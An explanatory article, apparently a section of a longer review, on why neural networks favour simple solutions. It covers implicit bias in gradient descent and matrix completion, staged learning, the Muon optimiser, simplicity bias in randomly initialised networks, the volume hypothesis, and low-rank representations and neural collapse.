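In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the theory to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. According to *Position* (2026), they also found that the margin kept growing on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR after the training error reached zero. However, a large margin does not determine what a nonlinear network learns. Soudry and colleagues point out that many different solutions can have the maximum margin and the same smallest norm, and they expect gradient descent to have further biases that select among them.

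### Matrices with missing entries

For networks with several inputs and outputs, researchers often study matrix completion, such as filling in a table of film ratings that has one row per viewer, one column per film, and most entries missing. If a few patterns of taste account for the ratings, the table has low rank, and the known entries may be enough to recover the rest. A linear network can fit the known entries if the table is written as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and both are trained. If the matrices are large enough, their product can have any rank, so the factorization itself does not force the rank to be low.

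Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent from small starting weights tended to reach fits with a low nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components. They conjectured that training would reach the fit with the lowest nuclear norm as the steps and the starting weights shrank towards zero. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) describes a proof for the special case in which the measurement matrices commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result.

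Two years later, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent leaned more strongly towards low rank than a method that minimises the nuclear norm directly. They suspected that no norm could describe what training was doing. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved them right with a two-by-two matrix that has one missing entry, x:

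| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The determinant is x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 for every x, so the rank is always 2 and the two singular values multiply to 1. If x is large, one singular value is large and the other is tiny, so the matrix is very close to having rank 1. Razin and Cohen measure this with the effective rank. They divide each singular value by their sum, calculate the entropy of the resulting shares and raise e to that power.

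| x | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Setting x = 0 minimises the nuclear norm, but lowering the effective rank means making x as large as possible. Gradient flow can make x large because it never changes the sign of the product matrix's determinant. With the usual symmetric random starts, that sign is positive half the time. During training the matrix has entries x and a in the first row and b and c in the second, so a positive determinant means that xc is greater than ab. As training fits the known entries, a and b approach 1 and c approaches 0. When c has fallen to 0.01, for example, x must be about 100 or more. As the loss goes to zero, x and every norm of the matrix go to infinity, while the effective rank falls towards 1.

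The theorem assumes that the layers start with matching sizes, and it doesn't cover starting points with a negative determinant. But it shows that norms can't explain gradient descent's preference in general, and Razin and Cohen's experiments with ordinary gradient descent showed the same growth in x. If the known 0 is replaced by a small nonzero number, the norms stay finite but can still end up far above their minimum. Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank better describes what gradient descent favours. They also found a bias towards low rank when they completed tables with more than two dimensions, which corresponds to training a certain type of nonlinear network.

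Small starting weights matter here too. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020), Li, Luo and Lyu note that large enough starting weights can put a network in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change during training. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) examined a related model that learns from long sequences and found that small starting weights gave a much lower test error than large ones, although training still did not reach the smallest nuclear norm.

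### Learning in stages

Compound growth also explains how low rank can arise without any penalty. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks learn the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. While it is near zero, each component grows exponentially at a rate set by a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs.

Suppose the two strongest components have singular values 3 and 1, and the weights start at about ε = 10⁻⁶. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved that when the stronger component reaches full size in a two-layer network, the weaker one is still only about ε^(1 − 1/3), or 10⁻⁴, so the network has a rank of almost exactly 1. Some error remains at this point, unlike in the two-weight example, where training ended because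 one weight was enough to fit the data. The loss therefore stays nearly flat while the weaker component grows, and then drops again.

The flat stretches occur near saddle points. At a saddle point all the slopes are zero, but the loss can still fall in some directions, as on a mountain pass. Researchers call this process saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If training stops during a flat stretch, the network has learned the strong components but not the weak ones. Chou and colleagues describe a theorem for linear networks in which stopping early gives a low-rank approximation if the components' strengths are far enough apart.

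Zhang, Saxe and Latham argue that the same mechanism operates in many architectures. Their measure of simplicity is the number of units that a network effectively uses, and what counts as a unit varies:

| Type of network | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|
| Linear | rank |
| With the activation function that returns zero for negative sums (ReLU) | kinks in the learned function |
| Convolutional | distinct image filters |
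| Self-attention, as in language models | attention heads, which combine information from different positions |

Two parts of the argument are theorems for all these architectures. First, if a narrow network has a point where the gradient of its loss is zero, any wider network of the same type has a corresponding point where it computes the same function. Second, if two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so the network continues to behave as though it had one neuron fewer. Neither theorem shows that training will pass near such points. Zhang, Saxe and Latham support that claim with simulations and an analysis of particular two-layer networks, part of which is heuristic.

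They also find that in linear networks the stages come from the data, and components of equal strength are learned together. In a simplified form of self-attention, the stages come from the random initialization, because a head that starts slightly ahead grows faster than the others.

For deep nonlinear networks, the proofs cover only parts of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how such networks leave the first saddle point, at zero. They proved that, in the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. In the sixteenth layer, it is therefore at least twice as large, which is a fairly mild form of low rank. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for all of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

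*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) follows the whole training process in nonlinear two-layer networks, under the restrictive assumption that all the training inputs are at right angles to one another. There, networks with only slightly more neurons than they need end with a somewhat larger norm than networks with far more. By this measure, the larger networks find simpler solutions even though they have more parameters.

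Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review factors that strengthen the staged pattern, including smaller starting weights, more layers, explicit penalties on the weights and noisier updates from small batches of examples. They see close parallels in practical networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. But they add that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of what happens and that no unified theory exists yet.

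*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compared how simple a mapping is with how quickly networks learn it. Networks learned simpler mappings faster in most of the settings tested. The exception was a ResNet image classifier trained with the Adam optimiser, which learned simpler mappings more slowly.

### Geometric complexity

Rank and the number of effective units describe a network's parts. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) proposed geometric complexity, which measures how steeply the learned function varies around the data. It is the sum of the squared slopes of each output with respect to each input, averaged over the training examples. For a classifier, the outputs are the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities.

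A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so its geometric complexity is the sum of its squared weights. This is 5 for the fit (1, 2) and 6.25 for the sparser fit (0, 2.5), so the sparser fit is more complex by this measure. For linear models, gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the exact fit with the lowest geometric complexity, by the same proof as for the norm.

ReLU networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and each piece contributes to geometric complexity in proportion to the number of training examples on it. Suppose a function of one input has a slope of 1 at 90 training examples and 10 at the other 10. Its geometric complexity is the mean squared slope, 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10² = 10.9. If the steep piece contained no examples, it would contribute nothing, so geometric complexity, like effective degree, may not reflect irregularities away from the data.

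To illustrate the idea, Dherin and colleagues trained a large network on ten points from a parabola. The network could have fitted the points with wild swings between them, but the learned curve started almost flat and bent gradually towards the points. At each level of training error, the curve seemed to be about as short as possible.

They then measured larger networks. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, geometric complexity fell as they strengthened explicit penalties on the size of the weights, the largest singular value of each layer, or the steepness of the loss. It also fell as they gave more of the training images wrong labels, a known form of regularisation. They report that high learning rates and small batches also keep geometric complexity low, though neither adds a penalty to the loss.

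Dherin and colleagues' explanation is partly theoretical. Some features of training are known to favour functions whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly, and they argue that this also makes the outputs change less when the inputs change. For example, if a network computes w₂ × w₁ × x, its slope with respect to w₁ is w₂x and its slope with respect to x is w₂w₁, so a smaller w₂ reduces both. For deep networks, the argument shows that training favours lower geometric complexity, but unlike the least-norm proof, it does not identify the function that training will reach.

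### Different optimisers

Most of these theorems concern gradient descent or gradient flow, but developers often train networks with other rules. Small changes to the rule may not affect the solution much. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, a linear classifier still approached the maximum margin when they added momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, or used small batches of examples. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the classifier separated the training data perfectly but did not approach the maximum margin.

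Batch size can make a difference in other cases. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a result in which training on small batches shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs, whereas gradient descent on the full dataset does so only with an explicit penalty.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, departs further from gradient descent. It treats the slopes for each layer as a matrix. Before updating the weights, it is designed to set all of that matrix's nonzero singular values to 1, so that strong and weak components move at the same speed.

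*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn two components, of strength 9 and 1. With gradient descent from small initial weights, the time needed to escape each saddle point is proportional to 1/strength, so the weak component takes about nine times as long as the strong one. With simplified Muon, both grow at the same rate. Each layer only has to reach the square root of a component's strength, 3 or 1, so the weak component is complete in a third of the time the strong one takes. Training is faster because it avoids the saddle points, but the network no longer passes through a series of simpler solutions. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent learns one head at a time and simplified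 Muon learns them all at once.

They tested whether this matters with a task that has a simple shared rule. A linear network with seven types of input and seven types of output always had to convert the same four items into the same four answers. During training it saw only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output type. It fitted these perfectly with both stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples for each step, and simplified Muon. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, the network also got the unseen combinations right, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4. When trained with simplified Muon, its shared layer had a much higher rank, and it failed on the unseen combinations.

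In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. It did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but poorly when trained with the full version of Muon.

Learning the strongest component first helps only if that component is the useful one. In a third experiment, each image of a handwritten digit contained a single pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit and, on images without the pixel, did better than networks trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because gradient descent learned the pixel first.

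All of these experiments were small, and Dragutinović and colleagues did not test Muon at the scale of practical language models. Stochastic gradient descent has the best-understood bias towards simplicity, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with it, because the runs become unstable.

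## Are networks biased towards simple functions before training?

The experiments with Muon suggest that the preference for simple solutions depends at least partly on the training rule, but some of it may exist before training starts. If most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions, even a search with no bias towards simplicity would tend to find a simple function. Researchers test whether most settings do this by setting the weights at random many times and recording which function the network computes each time.

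### From random weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study what they call the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Many settings can give the same function, as in the million-weight linear network, and some functions may come from far more settings than others.

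A single neuron with two yes-or-no inputs is small enough to work out exactly. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, with w₁, w₂ and b drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. There are four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 6%.

| Function | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 13/48, or 27% |
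| "x₁ and x₂"; its opposite | 1/48, or 2% |
| Ten others, such as "x₁ or x₂" and "copy x₁" | 2/48, or 4% |
| "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂"; its opposite | 0 |

The two constant functions take up more than half of the possible settings. The probabilities also depend on details that have little to do with simplicity. For example, "or" is twice as likely as "and" only because we wrote "no" as 0 instead of −1. The functions in the last row never appear because no single neuron can compute them. This is a limit of the model class, not a bias, so a clean test of bias needs a network that can compute nearly every function.

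### The Boolean experiment

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. If every function were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions.

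Instead, some functions came up again and again. The probabilities roughly followed Zipf's law, in which the function ranked r has probability

1 / (88.7 × r),

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and the tenth most common about once in 887. If the law holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only the top ten or so of these, so the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from other distributions made very little difference.

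All the frequent functions were simple. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function's outputs for the 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones and applied the Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to file compression. It splits the string into "words", ending each word as soon as it contains a sequence that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words times log₂(128) = 7, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A constant string counts as 7.

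The function that copies the last input gives 010101…, which splits into 0, 1 and a long remainder that only repeats what came before, so it has three words and a complexity of 21. The function that copies the second-to-last input gives 00110011…, which has four words and a complexity of 28, although the two functions differ only in which input they copy. The measure therefore depends slightly on the order of the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same bias towards simple functions when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression, or by two measures of sensitivity.

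### Why frequent functions have short descriptions

Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues had derived an upper bound for maps of this kind. If K(f) is the estimated description length of a function f, then

probability of f ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability that a function can have.

The bound uses the same idea as Morse code, which gives the most common letters the shortest signals. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, list all the functions with their probabilities and give the likely ones short codes. A function with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would get a code of about 10 bits. Its full description is this code plus the instructions for making the list. Those instructions are short compared with the description of a typical function on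 many inputs, so a likely function always has a short description.

The bound does not imply that a function with a short description will be common. A network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it, so the evidence that networks are biased comes from the experiment. The bound limits what form the bias can take.

Parity is a useful case because it has a short description but high sensitivity. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, analysed a simplified network with discrete weights, in which a function's probability falls exponentially with the length of the shortest rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …" that expresses it. The parity of seven bits is very complex by this measure, because its rule needs 64 bracketed groups, one for every input with an odd number of ones.

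Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. So many labellings of 1,000 images are possible that none would appear twice, so they estimated the probability of each labelling with a formula for infinitely wide networks. The more probable labellings were again simpler, measured this time by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed.

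### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results leave open whether the bias affects what a trained network learns. The bias is hard to change in networks with ReLU neurons, so some other property of these networks could be responsible for their performance. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ between 1 and 8. A large σ weakens the bias towards simple functions by putting a tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

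The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it made no errors, and was then tested on the other 64. This was repeated from 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, networks with σ = 1 made clearly fewer test errors than networks with σ = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex ones. The function that training reached most often was usually simpler than the target with σ = 1 and more complex with σ = 8. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance.

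Even with σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough to make a random draw likely to be simple, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many at K = 120 as at K = 20. If a function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is equally likely to have either complexity. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), each function at K = 20 is still 2⁹⁰ times as likely as each one at K = 120, but a random draw is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to have K = 120. Mingard and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled at σ = 1, whereas complex functions dominated at σ = 8.

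This design has a weakness, since σ sets the starting point of training as well as the probabilities of the functions. The size of the starting weights can affect gradient descent in its own right, as it does in matrix completion. Mingard and colleagues partly dealt with this by predicting the results of training without using any gradients. They multiplied the probability that a random network has complexity K by

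(1 − error)ᵐ,

the chance that a function with a given error rate fits m random training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity they averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions. The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks for both values of σ, which would be surprising if the starting point alone explained the difference.

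On MNIST and CIFAR-10, fully connected tanh networks with 200 neurons per layer also made more errors as σ or the number of layers increased. These networks were too large to make the same predictions about, so the only evidence here is that the pattern looks similar.

### Which parts of the architecture matter

Tanh networks can lose much of the bias, so it cannot be a property of all neural networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) looked for the components responsible. They gave untrained networks random weights and evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs. For a network with two inputs, this produces a greyscale picture of the function, which looks noisier the more complex the function is. They measured complexity using the frequencies of the waves that make up the function, the degree of the polynomials that approximate it, and Lempel–Ziv compression,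 and the three measures agreed closely.

| Component | Typical complexity of the random function |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU, which resemble ReLU | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations | no longer depends on weight size |
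| Multiplying activations together, as attention does | higher |
| More neurons per layer | unchanged |

ReLU differs from sine because scaling up a ReLU neuron's weight and bias doesn't change the shape of its function. Multiplying both by 6 only makes the output six times as large, whereas doing the same to a sine neuron fits six waves into the space of one.

The last row gives a reason not to infer complexity from size. Adding neurons to a layer adds parameters and lets the network represent more functions, but the functions it typically computes do not become more complex.

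Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies by summing sine waves of every frequency with random strengths. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

To test whether the bias survives training, researchers trained networks to add whole numbers in modular arithmetic and classify which half of the range the sum falls in. The lower the limit at which the sum wraps around to zero, the more often the answer alternates as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the version with the least frequent alternation. On the other two, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned a multiplier that raises the typical complexity of the networks' functions. Other activation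 functions failed even after tuning, so a single number for complexity does not describe everything an architecture favours.

They also separated the effect of the architecture from that of the starting weights more directly than Mingard and colleagues did. They took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent at weights that computed a complex one. Training did not end at a complex function, which suggests that the architecture still affects training after the first step.

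### Untrained language models

Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models with random weights already tend to generate low-complexity sequences. Teney and colleagues confirmed this with an untrained GPT-2. For each of 1,000 sets of random weights, they gave the model one random token and had it generate 100 more, choosing the most probable token each time. The sequences compressed fairly well, which means they were simpler than random text. Replacing the usual GELU activation with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with SELU, tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks.

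This is some evidence that the bias extends to architectures used in practice. But it is fairly indirect, because each set of weights contributed one sequence and a model can repeat itself without computing a simple function of its input. It also can't show how much of a trained language model's preference for simplicity comes from the architecture, since training on compressible text would encourage the same preference.

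### Guessing the weights

If architecture is mostly responsible for how well networks do on new data, they should do well even when their weights are found without gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss landscape is all you need* with a method they call Guess and Check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all the training examples correctly, and otherwise drew again. The network, a small image classifier called LeNet, had over 10,000 weights. A good result was not guaranteed, because LeNet could fit the training examples while getting all 10,000 test images wrong.

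On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, and wider networks did better. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that don't. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mostly because there are so many of them.

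The researchers rescaled each layer's weights and compared guessed and trained networks only if they had a similar loss. Under these conditions, a guessed network could be as good as a trained one. Without the loss matching, gradient descent did much better, because most guessed networks had a higher loss.

The training sets also had only 2 to 32 images. If a random network's labels were like coin tosses, fitting 32 images would take about 4.3 billion attempts, and each extra image would double that. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that improve the weights by trial and error, for instance by changing one weight at a time. The results were again similar to those of gradient descent. They acknowledged that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such methods do not sample the solutions evenly and may have biases of their own.

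Teney and colleagues repeated the guessing experiment with a different loss and got the same result, but guessing failed with their sine-wave network. They concluded that the good results come from how the architecture turns weights into functions, not from the loss.

### The 2026 reassessment

Later tests of the volume hypothesis gave conflicting results. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that networks found by guessing generalise worse than trained ones, and attributed the earlier result to its initialisation and loss normalisation. In 2026, Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with techniques from molecular dynamics. In many of their models, typical low-loss solutions performed at least as well as those reached by carefully tuned gradient descent.

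Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. Their method explores the possible weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The more often it has visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it is to enter that combination again, so it also reaches very rare combinations. They use the size of these reductions in probability to work out how many settings produce each combination.

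The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly by the smallest of the three networks, which has 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images. "Trained" is the average accuracy of a gradient method adapted to two-valued weights that uses all the training images at every step.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
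|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

With 30 images, random solutions scored well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the architecture contributed to accuracy. But training added about 30 percentage points on MNIST, compared with 13.5 when there were 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

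The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all 12 comparisons, which covered three networks, two datasets and two ways of training, but in four of them it grew between 300 and 600 images. Whether the gap shrinks also depends on how it is measured. In the MNIST columns above, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results do not establish that the advantage of training disappears with enough data. Testing this on larger datasets would probably be slow, since some runs took more than three weeks with only 600 images.

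Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the data it is later applied to, so the weights and the training set alone cannot determine how much volume the good solutions fill. They think that when the right function is simple, good solutions fill a large volume because the architecture is biased towards simple functions.

### What mathematicians can prove about random solutions

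Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random solutions can generalise in deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, and that we pick at random among all the settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit n examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the chosen network is off by more than a set tolerance is at most about

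w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof uses the fact that a large network can contain a small one in many ways. If the output depends on only 5 of the 100 neurons in each layer, the weights into those 5 must be close to particular values, with the weights from the other 95 neurons in the previous layer near zero. This constrains about 500 of the 10,000 weights between two layers. The other 9,500 can take almost any value because they barely affect the output. Solutions of this kind therefore fill a comparatively large volume of the space of possible weights, so randomly chosen weights can produce one without an optimiser.

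For w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, the product w × d × W × D is 10,000, while the large network has roughly 90,000 weights. The hidden constants make the bound too loose to predict the accuracy of a practical network. Madhow and Wang also proved a version for data with some wrong labels.

For other models, random choice fails. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in matrix completion, Guess and Check generalises worse as the network gets wider. In a wide two-layer linear network with random weights, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of many random terms. This makes the entries almost independent, so matching the known ones reveals little about the missing ones. Gradient descent from small weights can recover the missing entries because it favours low-rank matrices. Whether the bias before training or gradient descent matters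 more therefore depends on the model as well as on the amount of data.

### From small networks to large ones

The most direct comparison between training and choosing weights at random comes from the network with seven inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it many times on 118 of the 128 possible inputs and counted how often it learned each function. The frequencies were close to their estimates of how often random weights that fit the same examples would produce each function. But ordinary stochastic gradient descent could not fit the examples, so they used Adam and a variant that concentrates on examples the network gets wrong. The agreement also became much weaker when they assumed a smaller spread of weights in the random networks.

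These small tests may not capture how large networks behave. Mingard argues that stochastic optimisers approximate a random choice among the solutions in wide networks, but that this breaks down when a network learns features, that is, when training reshapes its representations to suit the task. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds. Random weights may therefore explain why a large network avoids wildly complex functions, but they explain much less about the representations it forms during training.

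## Are the representations inside trained networks simple?

A network can compute a simple function in a complicated way. Suppose it has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The first computes x + sin(50x), the second computes x − sin(50x), and the output is their sum. The sine terms cancel, so the network computes the straight line 2x, even though both hidden activations swing up and down about eight times as x goes from 0 to 1.

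A complex function can also have a simple representation. If the last hidden layer consists of a single neuron that holds the parity of ten input bits, its activations vary in only one direction, even though parity is as sensitive as a function of ten bits can be. Evidence that architecture and training favour simple functions therefore doesn't show whether the hidden representations are simple, and researchers have to measure the activations separately.

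### Counting directions

The usual first step is to record one layer's activations on many inputs, in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Suppose its singular values, the strengths of its independent directions, are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their sum is 8, so their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy of these shares is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.125 ln 0.125 + 0.125 ln 0.125) = 1.213,

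and the effective rank is e^1.213, or about 3.4. The ordinary rank is 4, because it counts every direction that isn't exactly zero.

| Singular values | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.2 |

Another common count is the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance. The variance along each direction is proportional to the square of its singular value. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the squares add up to 22. The first two directions cover 20/22, or 91%, and the third raises this to 21/22, or 95.5%, so the count is 3.

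Both counts can be high even when the activations have a simple curved structure. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might take an angle t as input and have activations cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 500t and sin 500t. Over all angles, these activations vary equally in 1,000 directions, so the effective rank is 1,000. But they all lie on one closed curve, and t alone locates any point on it. The intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set of activations, is therefore 1. One can estimate it by counting a point's neighbours within a given distance. Doubling that distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 2ᵏ in k dimensions.

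*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2019 studies that measured intrinsic dimension in trained networks. The studies, by Alessio Ansuini's and Stefano Recanatesi's groups, found that hidden activations lie near curved, low-dimensional surfaces, whose dimension can be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of neurons. Ansuini's group also found that the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer can strongly predict accuracy on test data. But a representation with a low intrinsic dimension can still be hard to use. In the example with 1,000 neurons, a tiny change in t can move the activations a long way.

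### Depth and low rank

Adding layers tends to reduce the number of directions along which a network's activations vary. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, first showed this in untrained networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, each 32 neurons wide. They drew 4,096 random settings of the weights and fed in 256 random inputs. For each network, they tabulated how similar the final activations were for each pair of inputs, then calculated the table's effective rank. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks, with or without nonlinear activation functions.

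In the linear networks, extra layers add no new functions and only change how often each function arises. Suppose every layer stretches one direction twice as much as another. After one layer, the singular values are 2 and 1, giving an effective rank of 1.9. After four layers, they are 16 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.25. After eight layers, the effective rank is 1.03. The stretched directions in random layers don't line up this neatly, but repeated multiplication still widens the gaps between strong and weak directions.

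When Huh and colleagues trained networks of different depths until they fitted a regression task exactly, the effective ranks moved towards the true rank of the task, but deeper networks still ended with lower ones. The effective rank also fell with depth in networks with six different nonlinear activation functions. The plotted values for these networks range from roughly 1.4 to 2.2, which correspond to about 4 and 9 directions because the plots leave out the last step of the calculation. Deeper linear networks also had lower effective ranks when trained with an evolutionary method or random search, so gradient descent cannot be the only cause.

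Networks with four or eight layers did best on new data, and those with more or fewer layers did worse, so a lower rank was not always better. In another experiment, deep networks had difficulty fitting linear functions of high rank that shallow networks fitted perfectly. The bias seems to help on natural images, where a few directions may capture most of what matters. Huh and colleagues improved classifiers on CIFAR and ImageNet by adding linear layers. They claim only that the final activations are simple, not that the learned functions are.

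### Neural collapse

Image classifiers often develop a tidy representation late in training. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the activations in the last hidden layer gather around the mean for each class, and the class means spread out evenly around their common centre. The weights of the output layer line up with the class means.

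The angle between the class means follows from the symmetry. Measure each mean from the common centre, scale it to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. With K classes, the centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(K − 1).

With three classes, the means form a triangle, with an angle of 120° between each pair. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. The ten means span nine equally strong directions, so a layer of 512 neurons would have an effective rank of 9.

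This is simple compared with what 512 neurons could do, but depth favours something even simpler. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a standard simplification in which training can set each example's activations freely, and several linear layers turn them into class scores. With a single linear layer, neural collapse gives the largest margin for weights of a given size. They proved that this is no longer true with three or more layers and at least four classes, even without a penalty on the weights. Neural collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there.

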